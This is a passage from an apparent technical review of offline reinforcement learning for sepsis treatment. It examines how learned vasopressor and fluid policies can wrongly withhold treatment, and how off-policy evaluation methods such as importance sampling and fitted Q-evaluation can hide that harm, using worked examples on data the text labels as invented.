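One explanation is that doctors treat similar patients so alike that the records contain too little variation to learn from. Another is that the doses varied but the differences had little effect on the scores. Park and colleagues could predict the doses only poorly from the patient's condition, especially for fluid, so some variation exists. They lean towards a combination of the two explanations, in which the variation is too small to cause measurable differences in outcome.

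They also acknowledge that their models may have failed to use the doses. SOFA somewhat supports this explanation because the score counts vasopressors, so knowing the upcoming doses should help predict it almost by definition.

Averaging over every hour could also hide a large effect. Suppose the decision to give a vasopressor is uncertain in only 5% of hours, doctors treat half the patients in those hours, and the drug shifts the score by half a standard deviation. If the error without dose information is one standard deviation, adding the doses reduces it by less than 0.002 standard deviations. The result is discouraging for a policy that covers every hour of intensive care, but it is weak evidence about the first hours of shock. A better test would include only patients with persistently low blood pressure who have not yet had the drug.

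### Penalising delay directly

A researcher who believes that delay is harmful can write a penalty for it into the reward. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics* does something similar, with a fixed penalty of 10 for breaking sepsis guidelines. If that penalty counts in full, it equals a third of the 30-point difference in reward between survival and death. If we ignore the smaller reward terms, the policy would then follow the guidelines unless doing so raised mortality by more than 33 percentage points.

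A penalty for delay works the same way. Suppose survival scores +100, death scores −100, and each window with low blood pressure and no vasopressor subtracts 5 points. The policy will then start the drug even if the records suggest that starting it raises mortality by 2 percentage points. Such a policy is not evidence that delay kills, because the researcher assumed this when setting the reward. The assumption is particularly doubtful for vasopressors, since current guidelines on when to start them are based on very low-certainty evidence.

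As an alternative, Nambiar and colleagues describe leaving safety rules out of the reward and imposing them as limits on what the policy may do. The value then measures only the health outcome. Researchers can compare the best policies with and without a rule to see whether the records support it.

### Medical dead-ends

Fatemi and colleagues used a different reward to look for treatments to avoid. They define a *dead-end* as a state from which a patient will die whatever doctors do next. To find such states, they trained one network with a reward of −1 for death and another with a reward of +1 for recovery. Both rewards were zero otherwise. They used no discount, so a death 20 windows later counts as much as an immediate one.

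If the first network's values, Q_D, are accurate, they have a simple meaning:

−Q_D(s, a) = the lowest possible probability of death after action a,

assuming the best treatment from the next window on. In a dead-end, Q_D is −1 for every action. The method limits how often a policy may choose an action to 1 + Q_D, so an action with at least an 80% risk of death may be chosen at most 20% of the time.

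Fatemi and colleagues applied this to 19,611 patients in MIMIC-III, with four-hour windows and the usual 25 actions. They raised a red flag when Q_D was −0.25 or lower and the recovery value was 0.75 or lower. To flag a whole state, they used the median over its actions. A red flag therefore starts at an estimated risk of death of only 25%, and they warn against reading it as a true dead-end.

In the test data, 12.2% of the treatments given to patients who died had a red flag 24 hours before the end of the record, compared with 0.6% among survivors. Four hours before the end, the figures were 20.1% and 0.5%.

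The team also looked at 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors around the time of their first flag. The estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, just as doses of fluid and vasopressor rose sharply. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have helped push patients into dead-ends. But the doctors may equally have been responding to patients who were already deteriorating, and four-hour windows can't show whether the treatment or the deterioration came first. The team replies that the two groups had similar SOFA scores and values beforehand, but the groups may still have differed in ways the records missed.

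The method can in principle flag the no-treatment action, since it is one of the 25. But it flags an action based on the risk of death that follows, not on how much worse the action is than the alternatives. Suppose the lowest possible risk of death is 20% after no dose and 2% after a low dose. Withholding the drug causes 18 extra deaths per 100 patients but gets no red flag. If the risks are 60% and 58%, both actions get a red flag, although the choice hardly matters. To find harmful omissions, researchers would have to compare the Q_D of no dose with that of the best dose in the same state. Fatemi and colleagues give no separate results for zero doses.

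Even that comparison could exaggerate the harm of a zero dose, because Fatemi and colleagues' definition of death includes cases in which staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. Doctors might also treat a dead-end flag as a reason to give up on a patient. Fatemi and colleagues say that nobody should use the method on its own to deny treatment.

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a more cautious version on 6,188 patients in MIMIC-IV, a later release of the same hospital's records. They estimated the range of possible outcomes for each action, judged the action by the average of its worst outcomes, and added conservative Q-learning. Warnings came about ten hours earlier on average than with the original method. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for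 guessing and 1 for perfectly separating patients who survived from those who died, rose from 0.66 to 0.79.

The original method reached 0.77 once conservative Q-learning was added, so most of the improvement did not require the new risk measure. These figures measure how well the flags predict death, and a model can predict death without identifying any treatment or omission that caused it. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the actions.

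## Checking what the learned policy recommends for the sickest patients

The trained policy gives a dose for every state, so a researcher can look up what it recommends for a patient in shock. This needs no new data and takes far less work than estimating how many patients the policy would save. It makes sense to start with the sickest patients, because they stand to lose the most if the policy wrongly withholds a drug and the records contain the fewest untreated people like them.

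Two opposite faults can lead a policy to withhold too much treatment. An algorithm without safeguards may favour no treatment for the sickest patients because doctors almost never left them untreated, so the data contain hardly any deaths among such patients without treatment. A cautious algorithm stays close to what doctors did most often, which was to give little or no treatment.

### Untried actions

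When Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard algorithm to their sepsis data in 2018, the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Doctors treat most such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. Treatment therefore has a low estimated value in the records, which contain almost no untreated patients for comparison. Because SOFA counts vasopressor use, many of these patients were probably already on a vasopressor, and following the recommendation would have meant stopping it.

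Suppose 500 patients reach a state with a SOFA score of 15. All of them get a high dose of norepinephrine, and 300 die. On the scale from −100 to +100, the high dose has a value of −20. Because no patient in this state got a zero dose, its value stays at the algorithm's starting guess. If that guess is 0, the policy recommends withholding the drug from all 500, even if 450 of them would die without it.

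A value of 0 corresponds to 50% mortality, so the guess is higher than the value of any treatment after which more than half of patients die. In a milder state where 10% of treated patients die, treatment has a value of 80 and the same guess does no harm, so the error affects the sickest patients. A neural network has no separate starting guess for each state, but it can make the same mistake. It estimates the value of withholding the drug from the sickest patients using other patients' records, in which most people who received no drug did well because they didn't need it.

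The policy can also make mistakes about rarely tried actions. Suppose that in each of 100 states, 60% of patients die without the drug and 40% die with it, but only six patients per state went untreated. In about 18 of those states, at least four of the six will survive by chance, and the policy will wrongly withhold the drug. With 60 untreated patients per state, this error would occur in fewer than one state in 1,000.

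The simplest remedy is to let the policy choose only among actions that doctors took reasonably often in the same state. Gottesman and colleagues recommend this, and the AI Clinician used a cut-off of five occurrences. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) keeps the rare actions but adds a second reward based on how rare each one is. The new policy has to do at least as well as the doctors on both rewards.

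A cut-off also needs a sensible fallback. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code in *Trajectory Inspection*, and mention in a footnote that the policy defaults to no treatment if no action in a state reaches the cut-off. A zero dose recommended for that reason is a programming choice unsupported by evidence.

### Common actions

Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of rarely recorded actions, which can make a policy too passive. Nambiar and colleagues used sepsis data from 18,923 intensive-care stays, in which the most common of the 25 actions, at 27.1% of decisions, was the lowest dose of both fluid and vasopressor. They warn that existing offline methods may therefore recommend treatment that is not intensive enough.

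If each state has its own entry in a table, the training objective gives

adjusted value = ordinary value − α · (m/p − 1),

where p is the share of doctors' decisions in that state that went to the action, and α sets the strength of the caution. The method also spreads some probability over all the actions when it looks for overestimated values, and m is the share that this action gets.

In a hypothetical state, 40% of patients die after no dose and 30% die after a low dose. Nambiar and colleagues score survival +1 and death −1, so the ordinary value is 0.20 for no dose and 0.40 for the low dose. If doctors give no dose in 90% of cases, α is 0.1, and m is one half for both options, the value of no dose rises to 0.24 and the value of the low dose falls to 0. The policy then withholds the drug, although the records show ten fewer deaths per 100 patients with the low dose.

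The penalty depends on what doctors did in each state, so a high overall share of zero doses need not affect patients in shock unless the model can't distinguish them from milder patients or doctors often wait even when shock has begun. If waits like that of the man with pneumonia are common, a cautious algorithm will tend to recommend waiting.

### Resampling the records

Nambiar and colleagues address this by changing how often each action appears in the training data. They calculate the average number of rows per action, then draw rows at random for each action, with repeats allowed. Undersampling reduces the common actions towards the average, oversampling increases the rare ones, and the combined version gives every action the same number of rows. The mix of patient outcomes after each action stays the same, apart from random variation in the draw.

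In the two-option example, equal numbers make p one half for both options. The penalties disappear, the values return to 0.20 and 0.40, and the policy gives the drug.

On the sepsis data, the combined version cut the most common action to about a sixth of its original frequency and made the rarest nearly 24 times as frequent. The policy then recommended high doses of both treatments more often. Its agreement with doctors' choices fell from 30.1% to 25.3%, and its estimated score rose from 0.175 to 0.210, compared with 0.095 for the doctors. But the gain could easily be noise, because the scores came from only three random splits of the data and had standard deviations of 0.018 and 0.035. Just lowering α from 1 to 0.1 gave a score of 0.203.

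The effect was clearer in the same team's diabetes data. Doctors left treatment unchanged at 51.2% of visits where blood sugar control was worse than the target. At such visits, conservative Q-learning recommended stepping up treatment 37.8% of the time, slightly less often than the doctors did. With combined resampling, it did so 76.1% of the time. Ordinary deep Q-learning, which has no conservative penalty, recommended stepping up treatment at 97.5% of these visits but agreed with the doctors on only 1.5% of all decisions.

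Resampling adds no patients, so if six severely ill people went untreated, copying their rows 24 times makes the algorithm less cautious about them without strengthening the evidence. Resampling also doesn't correct confounding by indication. The dose comparison for sepsis pools all patients, so some of the extra treatment may have gone to people who didn't need it.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

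Jeter and colleagues wanted to know why a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors had scored so well in the AI Clinician paper. They rebuilt the AI Clinician with one-hour windows and data from 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments and 40% of whom died. The best policy's estimated value corresponded to a mortality of about 30%.

They then plotted one patient's blood pressure alongside the doses the doctors gave and the doses the policy recommended. Between hours 20 and 35, the pressure was below 65 mmHg for much of the time, but their version of the policy recommended no treatment. They concluded that the policy had failed to learn how blood pressure relates to the need for fluids and vasopressors, despite its high score. They blamed the evaluation method, patient states that didn't include trends over time, and a reward based on survival alone. They thought the original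 paper's claims could cause great harm if hospitals used the system on patients.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a single "cherry-picked" trajectory from a very different model. They also argued that the patient's doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor dose, which suggested some unusual circumstance missing from the data. Their own policy gave more vasopressor than doctors did, mostly at low doses. They added that in 513 of its 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time.

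The objection to the single patient is fair, since one plot can't show how often the fault occurs. But an average over all patients doesn't answer the criticism either, because a policy can give more vasopressor overall and still withhold it from the patients in deepest shock. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, doctors took the recommended action at most 5% of the time. Settling the argument would require counting the hours of low blood pressure in which the original policy recommends no treatment.

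### How much the design choices matter

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, by Lu, Shahn and colleagues, found this combination of more treatment overall and less for the sickest. They applied deep Q-learning to the records of 7,956 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. The baseline used one-hour windows, included past treatment in the state, and gave a reward in each window for a fall in the predicted risk of death. They then changed five design choices: treatment history, window length, reward, the type of network that summarised each patient's history, and the random starting point of training.

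| Version | Windows with no vasopressor recommended |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% |
| Different history network | 23% |
| No treatment history in the state | 0% |
| Four-hour windows | 29% |

Every version in the table recommended vasopressors far more often than doctors gave them. Doctors gave none in 84% of one-hour windows and 74% of four-hour windows. Leaving out treatment history raised the average recommended vasopressor dose to between 1.6 and 1.8 times the baseline. Longer-term rewards made the policies more aggressive and less stable, and one such reward led to a policy that recommended the top fluid dose 40% of the time. Changing only the random starting point produced policies with similar estimated values but noticeably different vasopressor doses.

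The pattern changed when Lu and colleagues grouped patients by SOFA score. For patients scoring below 5, the two versions of the policy they examined recommended a vasopressor five to seven times as often as doctors gave one. For high-risk patients, the policies rarely recommended the maximum dose of both treatments, which doctors commonly gave. Lu and colleagues suspect that the method had not adjusted properly for severity and was relying on estimates for actions that doctors seldom took.

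That was in 2020, two years after the report by Gottesman and colleagues. Both teams used algorithms without the safeguards of conservative Q-learning. A newer policy may not have the same fault, but its developers would need to check.

Other learned policies have recommended different changes to treatment. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studied the first 24 hours of sepsis in 6,660 patients from MIMIC-IV, using two-hour windows and an algorithm that stays close to doctors' actions. The learned policy would have had 14.1% of patients on vasopressors in the first window and 13.7% in the second, compared with the actual 10.7% and 11.8%. It chose larger doses of norepinephrine and vasopressin and smaller doses of a third group that included epinephrine and dopamine. Fluid volumes hardly changed. The reward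 penalised every rise in SOFA, which discourages vasopressor use, so this penalty can't explain the increase.

By contrast, Liu and colleagues' learned policy chose the highest vasopressor doses less often than doctors did for patients in septic shock. These studies differ in their patients, time windows and rewards, so the disagreement doesn't show which policy is wrong. But a researcher who trained only one of these policies could easily mistake the result of a design choice for a medical discovery. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, still describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective and hypothesis-generating.

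### Counting the recommended zeros

The inspection can begin with a table like the one below, which uses invented data. It covers 9,000 one-hour windows in which the patient has had adequate fluid, is not yet on a vasopressor and has no order ruling one out. Excluding patients already on a vasopressor also prevents the drug from inflating their SOFA scores. The last column counts distinct patients, since one untreated patient can contribute many windows.

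| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | Lactate (mmol/L) | SOFA | Windows | Policy recommends zero | Doctors gave zero | Patients behind the doctors' zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or more | 2 or less | 2–5 | 6,000 | 5,700 (95%) | 5,820 (97%) | 2,100 |
| 65 or more | Over 2 | 6–10 | 1,500 | 1,200 (80%) | 1,275 (85%) | 610 |
| Under 65 | 2 or less | 6–10 | 800 | 480 (60%) | 320 (40%) | 190 |
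| Under 65 | Over 2 | 6–10 | 500 | 150 (30%) | 100 (20%) | 70 |
| Under 65 | Over 2 | 11 or more | 200 | 140 (70%) | 8 (4%) | 5 |

In the bottom row, the policy recommends no vasopressor in 70% of windows, whereas doctors gave none in 4%. This difference doesn't show in the totals. Over all 9,000 windows, the policy recommends no vasopressor 85% of the time and doctors gave none 84% of the time, so a paper that reported only these totals would suggest that the policy hardly differs from current practice.

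Those 140 recommendations depend on five untreated patients. If two of them died, the 95% confidence interval for mortality without the drug runs from about 5% to 85%, wide enough to fit almost any conclusion. Chart review might also show that some of the five were already dying or had received an unrecorded dose.

In the middle row, patients have low blood pressure but normal lactate, and the policy again withholds treatment more often than the doctors did. Doctors left 190 patients in this row untreated. If 38 of them died, the interval for the death rate would be about 15% to 26%, which is precise enough to compare with similar patients who got the drug, after adjusting for severity. Some people may tolerate a pressure slightly below 65, so the policy's recommendation could be a real finding, and doctors' disagreement alone isn't enough reason to dismiss it.

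The researcher can next list the individual disagreements, including the at least 132 windows in the bottom row where the policy recommends zero and the doctors gave the drug. These can be sorted by the predicted benefit of giving zero instead of the doctors' dose, with a note of how many untreated patients support each estimate. Large predicted benefits based on only a few patients are the first to investigate. The table is also worth repeating for policies trained from several random starting points, because the starting point changed the doses so much in Lu and colleagues' study.

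### Reviewing individual patients

Clinicians also need to read the charts, because the numbers don't show why a particular recommendation looks odd. Ji and colleagues developed a procedure for this and tested it on their reconstruction of the AI Clinician, trained on data from 20,090 admissions. As warning signs, they looked for states where the policy recommended much more aggressive treatment than doctors usually gave, and patients for whom the model predicted a much better outcome than the real one. They then used the model to simulate each patient's course under the policy five times and compared the results with the medical notes.

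One patient was recovering well after heart bypass surgery. Doctors most often gave patients in her state about 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor, while the policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor. Doctors chose the usual treatment 161 times, and 13 of those patients died. They chose the recommended treatment only six times, and all six patients survived. If the true mortality were 8% under both treatments, all six would survive about 60% of the time.

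The simulations also left too many survivors on vasopressors. Among simulated patients who left intensive care alive, 52.8% were still on one at the end, compared with 4.9% of real patients. Ji and colleagues attribute this partly to the data, in which every stay was cut off after 20 windows and the final outcome attached there, so the model predicted discharges far too early.

The other patient had died, but all five simulations predicted survival. His notes showed advanced lung cancer, and he moved to comfort care 12 days after his data ended. No choice of fluid or vasopressor was likely to have saved him.

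Ji and colleagues mostly found overtreatment. In the 100 states where doctors had most rarely taken the recommended action, doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99, and the policy recommended one in 87. But their first search rule flags only surprisingly aggressive recommendations, so it would miss a policy that leaves shock untreated. To find omissions, researchers should reverse the rule and look for states where the policy recommends much less than doctors usually gave. In the invented table, the reversed rule flags the bottom row.

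For each patient in that row, reviewers could ask why the doctors started the drug, what the model predicts would happen without it, and whether that prediction is medically plausible. If a simulated patient's blood pressure rises from 50 to 75 mmHg with no treatment and no other explanation, the model is probably wrong.

### Hard limits

Some recommendations are too dangerous to depend on the learned values alone. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis resuscitation as part of a safety assessment of the AI Clinician. Researchers can turn hazards like these into rules that forbid certain actions in certain states.

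Nambiar and colleagues describe a simple way to apply such rules after training:

recommended action = the allowed action with the highest Q(s, a).

They tested it on diabetes with four rules, such as not starting metformin in patients with very poor kidney function. Conservative Q-learning at its standard setting already followed the rules 98.7% to 99.7% of the time, so enforcing them changed little. Ordinary deep Q-learning followed them 88.1% to 94.3% of the time.

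For withheld treatment, the rule has to forbid the zero dose. For example, it could bar the policy from choosing zero when pressure has stayed below 65 for an hour after adequate fluid, lactate is above 2 and SOFA is at least 11, unless the record contains a reason not to give the drug. This would overrule most or all of the 140 zeros in the bottom row. The rule also needs a minimum dose, because otherwise a policy could satisfy it with a trace of norepinephrine.

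A limit makes the policy safer only if the rule is right, and the evidence on when to start vasopressors is weak. It seems best to reserve limits for patients whom almost no doctor would leave untreated. In less certain cases, the system could give no recommendation and leave the decision to the doctor. Researchers should report how often a limit changed the policy's recommendation, because a policy that needed correcting in 70% of windows for the sickest patients hadn't learned how to treat them.

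Another kind of limit applies to the patient's condition. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* adds a safety cost that counts how many clinical warning criteria a patient meets at each decision, with lactate as the main one. The cost is meant to catch policies that lose little reward while letting patients drift into danger. It can detect withheld treatment without a rule about any particular drug, but when the patients are simulated, this depends on their condition getting worse in the simulator when treatment stops.

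### Whether inspection favours current practice

If clinicians judge the recommendations, they may reject whatever differs from their usual practice, and a policy that only copies doctors can't improve on them. *TECM* (2025), a study of heparin for sepsis in surgical patients, lists heavy reliance on expert judgement as a problem in assessing AI treatment strategies. Komorowski and colleagues made a similar point in reply to Jeter and colleagues, who had argued that the two-thirds of patients who never received a vasopressor did not need the AI Clinician. Komorowski's group said this argument treats doctors as the gold standard, when an algorithm might find useful treatment patterns that are new or uncommon.

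This is a serious objection to measuring a policy's quality by how often it agrees with doctors. In Nambiar and colleagues' diabetes data, doctors often left treatment unchanged when blood sugar control was poor, so a policy that always agreed with them would have repeated the omission.

But a careful inspection includes checking what evidence supports each disagreement between the policy and the doctors. In the invented table, the policy's 480 zeros in the middle row would pass this check for now and its 140 in the bottom row wouldn't, even though doctors might dislike both. Gottesman and colleagues argue that records can help identify the best of the decisions doctors made, but can't reveal an excellent treatment that nobody tried. A new treatment pattern with five patients behind it may still be worth studying, but for reasons other than those records.

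Clinicians can also judge a recommendation against physiology instead of habit. Jeter and colleagues plotted a patient whose doctors had tolerated very low blood pressure for hours, so they were hardly demanding that the policy copy current practice. Researchers could further reduce the influence of habit by showing reviewers two courses of treatment for the same patient without revealing which one the doctors chose.

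Lu and colleagues suggest a check that initially relies less on clinical opinion. Researchers would train policies under many reasonable settings and look for recommendations that most of the policies share. Experts would then assess whether those recommendations are plausible, and epidemiologists would estimate their effects with more stable methods. Policies trained on the same records can still agree because they share a bias, particularly if they all lack the same information about why doctors withheld the drug.

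## Estimating how a policy would perform from past records

A policy's recommendations show which patients it would leave untreated, but not how many of them would die. Researchers use *off-policy evaluation* to estimate that number from records made under the clinicians' policy. A policy that never gives vasopressors is a good test of these methods. In the invented cohort of 10,000 patients with low blood pressure, never treating would raise mortality from 12.3% to 16.0%. A method that ranks this policy above current practice can't be trusted to detect the harm of withheld treatment.

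### Reweighting patients whose care matched the policy

*Importance sampling* relies on the patients who happened to get the care that the policy recommends. Each patient gets a weight, and the estimate is the weighted average of their rewards:

w = [π(a₀ | s₀) / μ(a₀ | s₀)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / μ(a_T | s_T)]

V(π) ≈ (1/n) · Σ w · R

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the tested policy chooses action a in state s, μ(a | s) is the probability that clinicians chose it, R is the patient's total reward and n is the number of patients. A patient's weight is zero if clinicians did something the policy would never do, and large if they did what the policy recommends but clinicians rarely do, as in an emulated trial.

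In the cohort, doctors withheld the drug from 90% of mildly ill patients and 10% of severely ill ones. To evaluate a policy of never treating, the method discards everyone who got the drug. It gives each untreated mild patient a weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11, and each untreated severe patient a weight of 1/0.1, or 10. Weighting raises the 360 deaths among untreated mild patients to 400 and the 120 among untreated severe patients to 1,200, for a total of 1,600 deaths per 10,000 patients, the correct 16%.

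If the state leaves out severity, every patient seems to have had a 74% chance of going untreated. All 7,400 untreated patients therefore get the same weight, and estimated mortality is their raw 6.5%, about half the rate under current practice. Testing on held-out patients doesn't expose the error, because doctors used the same criteria to decide which of them to treat.

### When no severely ill patient matches

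Importance sampling can also fail when the state includes severity, because it multiplies together the weights from each decision. Suppose doctors decide whether to treat in each of five windows, with the same chances each time, and that mortality without any treatment is still 5% for mild patients and 60% for severe ones. The chance that a severe patient goes untreated throughout is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Among 2,000 severe patients, the researcher can expect 0.02 records of one who was never treated.

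About 98 times in 100, then, the data contain no such patient, so the formula counts only the deaths in the mild group and puts mortality under never treating at 4%. When the data do contain one, that patient has a weight of 100,000, and if the patient died, estimated mortality is 1,004%. Statisticians call the estimator unbiased because its average over many imaginary data sets would be exactly 16%, but a hospital has only one data set.

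Researchers usually prefer *weighted importance sampling*, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n and so keeps the estimate within the range of outcomes that patients actually had. But when no severe patient matches, it averages over the mild ones alone and gives a mortality of 5%, less than half the rate under current practice. Resampling the patients to get a confidence interval doesn't help, because with 4,724 mild patients untreated throughout, the interval runs from about 4.4% to 5.6%, well below 16%.

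Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*. They built a sepsis policy around a mathematical model of the circulation and explained why they gave its estimated value little prominence. Doctors rarely leave critically ill patients untreated, so when the policy being evaluated never treats such patients, their records get weights close to zero. This removes most of the deaths from the estimate, and an obviously bad policy gets a very high score. The exception they mention is patients whose families decide to stop treatment, and those records could lower the estimate.

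Gottesman and colleagues split their sepsis cohort at random into training and test sets 50 times, learned a policy from each training set and applied four versions of importance sampling to the test sets. Estimates from the unweighted versions varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of −100 to +100. Weighted per-decision importance sampling was the version that made never treating look best. It weights each reward using only the decisions made up to that point, which helps little when the only reward comes at the end.

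The estimate for the learned policy was based on very few patients. Of the 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received the recommended treatment in every window. Their stays averaged 3.7 windows, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 windows for the whole cohort. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action in each state matched only 167 patients, whose stays averaged six windows.

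Most stays that match a policy throughout are short, because each extra window gives doctors another chance to depart from its recommendations. If doctors follow the policy's recommendation 40% of the time, about 6% of three-window stays will match throughout, but only about seven in a million 13-window stays will. Losing nearly all the long stays removes the most important evidence about withheld treatment, because the harm may take days to appear.

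### Effective sample size

The usual warning sign is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size equals the number of patients with nonzero weight if those weights are all equal, and is close to 1 if one patient has nearly all the weight. The count of 25 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' study is more generous because it includes everyone whose weight is above zero, however small.

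Rhee computed the effective sample size for the stroke policy and got 0.21% of 44,894 patients, or about 94 people, even though the policy made only two decisions per patient. One reason is that doctors chose the most common of the six treatments 35 times as often as the rarest. Rhee recommends against relying on importance sampling when the effective sample size is below 10% of the cohort.

A single figure for the whole cohort can be badly misleading, though. These are the figures for never treating in the invented cohort:

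| Decisions | Severity | Untreated throughout | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One window | Mild | 7,200 | 1.11 | 7,200 |
| One window | Severe | 200 | 10 | 200 |
| One window | All | 7,400 | Mixed | 3,460 |
| Five windows | Mild | 4,724 | 1.69 | 4,724 |
| Five windows | Severe | 0 | None | 0 |
| Five windows | All | 4,724 | 1.69 | 4,724 |

The overall effective sample size is larger with five windows than with one, because no severe patients remain in the estimate and the remaining weights are all equal. It is 47% of the cohort, well above Rhee's threshold, even though the estimate includes nobody from the group where three-quarters of the deaths would occur. Researchers should therefore report the effective sample size separately for each level of severity.

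### Plotting mortality against distance from the recommended dose

Some researchers avoid weights by plotting mortality against the gap between the dose a patient got and the dose the policy recommends. The plot is usually U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the gap is zero. This can look like evidence that patients do best when doctors happen to follow the policy.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the plot for their learned policy and got the expected U-shaped curve. They then drew it for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anyone. Both curves were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors all three were indistinguishable.

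Under the never-treat policy, the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given is just the dose given. Mortality rises with that dose because sicker patients get more treatment (confounding by indication). The plot of mortality against the gap would therefore make never treating look good in the invented cohort too, even though the policy would cause deaths.

The random policy gives a similar curve because of the way researchers divide the doses. Most doses are small but a few are very large, so the zero level and the lower three quartiles lie close together on the plot. With the AI Clinician's dose levels, a patient who got 1.5 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine has a gap of 1.50 if the policy recommends nothing, 1.46 if it recommends the middle of the second level, 1.35 for the third and about 1.17 for the fourth. The patient appears in nearly the same place on the plot unless the policy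 recommends the top level. For most patients, then, the plot shows how ill they were and almost nothing about the policy.

Dose levels of equal width would reduce the effect, but nearly all patients would then fall into the lowest few levels. Gottesman and colleagues advise against using such plots at all. The same objection applies to the finding that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations.

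### Fitted Q-evaluation

Another approach is to predict what would happen under the policy, without looking for whole stays that match it. *Fitted Q-evaluation* resembles Q-learning, but it uses the tested policy's action in the next state instead of the best one. Starting from a guess for Q, it computes a target for each recorded window,

y = r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)),

where r is the reward and π(s′) is the policy's action in the next state. It fits a model that predicts these targets from the state and the recorded action, recomputes the targets with the new model, and repeats until the values settle. The policy's estimated value is the average of Q(s₀, π(s₀)) over the patients' starting states.

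With a single decision, this means averaging the fitted mortality of untreated patients over the whole cohort, which gives 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%. Over five windows, the method has a large advantage over importance sampling. About 200 severe patients go untreated in each window, so it can learn from about 1,000 untreated windows instead of 0.02 of a record.

It can do this only by joining pieces of different patients' stays. A patient who missed the drug in window 5 after four treated windows may stand in for someone who had never received it. If the state doesn't record earlier untreated windows, the estimate can therefore understate the harm of prolonged withholding.

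The fitted model must also be able to represent the true values. Suppose doctors had treated all 2,000 severe patients, of whom 800 died, and the researcher fits a model in which the drug changes mortality by the same number of percentage points in everyone. Withholding the drug adds one point among mild patients, so the model predicts 41% mortality for untreated severe patients, but the true figure is 60%. Its estimate for never treating is 12.2%, barely above the 11.9% under this version of current practice. Importance sampling would at least have shown an effective sample size of zero for the severe group, whereas fitted Q-evaluation extrapolates from the mild patients without warning the researcher.

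Fitted Q-evaluation is much better than quoting the values that a learning algorithm produced during training. In about 450 training runs, Rhee found that those values were 5 to 131 times the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee also cites a 2021 comparison by Tang and Wiens, in which fitted Q-evaluation ranked policies well (a rank correlation of 0.89) and the training values ranked them poorly (below 0.3). But a good ranking doesn't guarantee an accurate value. Fitted Q-evaluation also produced the stroke policy's apparent gain, which faded once Rhee removed baseline severity from the reward.

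### Doubly robust estimators

A *doubly robust* estimator starts from a model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, the formula is

V(π) ≈ (1/n) · Σ [Q(s, π(s)) + w · (R − Q(s, a))].

Q(s, π(s)) is the predicted reward under the policy, and R − Q(s, a) is the model's error in predicting what happened to the patient. When there are several decisions, the estimator adds a correction of this kind in each window.

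Suppose the model again predicts 41% mortality for the 200 untreated severe patients in the original cohort. That is 82 deaths, but 120 occurred. Each of the 38 extra deaths has a weight of 10, so they add 380 deaths per 10,000 patients and raise the estimate from 12.2% to the correct 16.0%. The method gets its name because the estimate is right, apart from chance, if either the weights or the model is right. Both approaches still assume that there are no unmeasured common causes.

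No severe patient in the records goes untreated for five consecutive windows, so the records cannot fully correct the model's prediction of how these patients would fare untreated. A doubly robust estimate therefore depends on the model for the patients whom withholding treatment would harm most.

The model can also make every policy look better than it is. With Gottesman and colleagues' discounting, the clinicians' value is about 30, and a value of 50 would imply that nobody died. A model-based estimate of about 70 could be right only if nobody died and stays also shrank from 13 windows to fewer than six. The learned policy appeared better than the clinicians' under their weighted doubly robust estimator, which used such a model. The advantage disappeared under weighted importance sampling, which uses no model.

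### Errors in the clinicians' policy

Calculating the weights requires the probability that doctors would give each treatment. Hospitals don't record this probability, so researchers have to estimate it, and small errors have large effects when it is low. If a severe patient's chance of going untreated is estimated at 16% instead of 10%, the weight falls from 10 to 6.25. Weighted importance sampling then gives a mortality of 12.4% for never treating, about the same as current practice. If the chance is estimated at 4%, the weight is 25 and the mortality estimate is 26%. An error of six percentage points can therefore hide the harm of withholding treatment or greatly exaggerate it. Estimating 16% instead of 10% in each of five windows makes the combined weight too small by a factor of about ten.

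In a simple navigation task, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) found that an average error of 0.06 in the estimated action probabilities could change a policy's estimated value by more than 50% (*Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*).

They then compared models of doctors' behaviour on sepsis records, using the treatments that doctors gave to the most similar patients in a held-out set as a reference. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of probability that a model assigns to the wrong actions.

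| SOFA score | Neural network | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 5–9 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 10–13 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 14–23 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

The nearest-neighbour model, which looks up what happened to similar patients, did better at every level of severity. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the reference also came from nearest neighbours. But the neural network's error was twice as large for the sickest patients as for the least sick. The sickest patients have the fewest records, and a wrong weight matters most for them.

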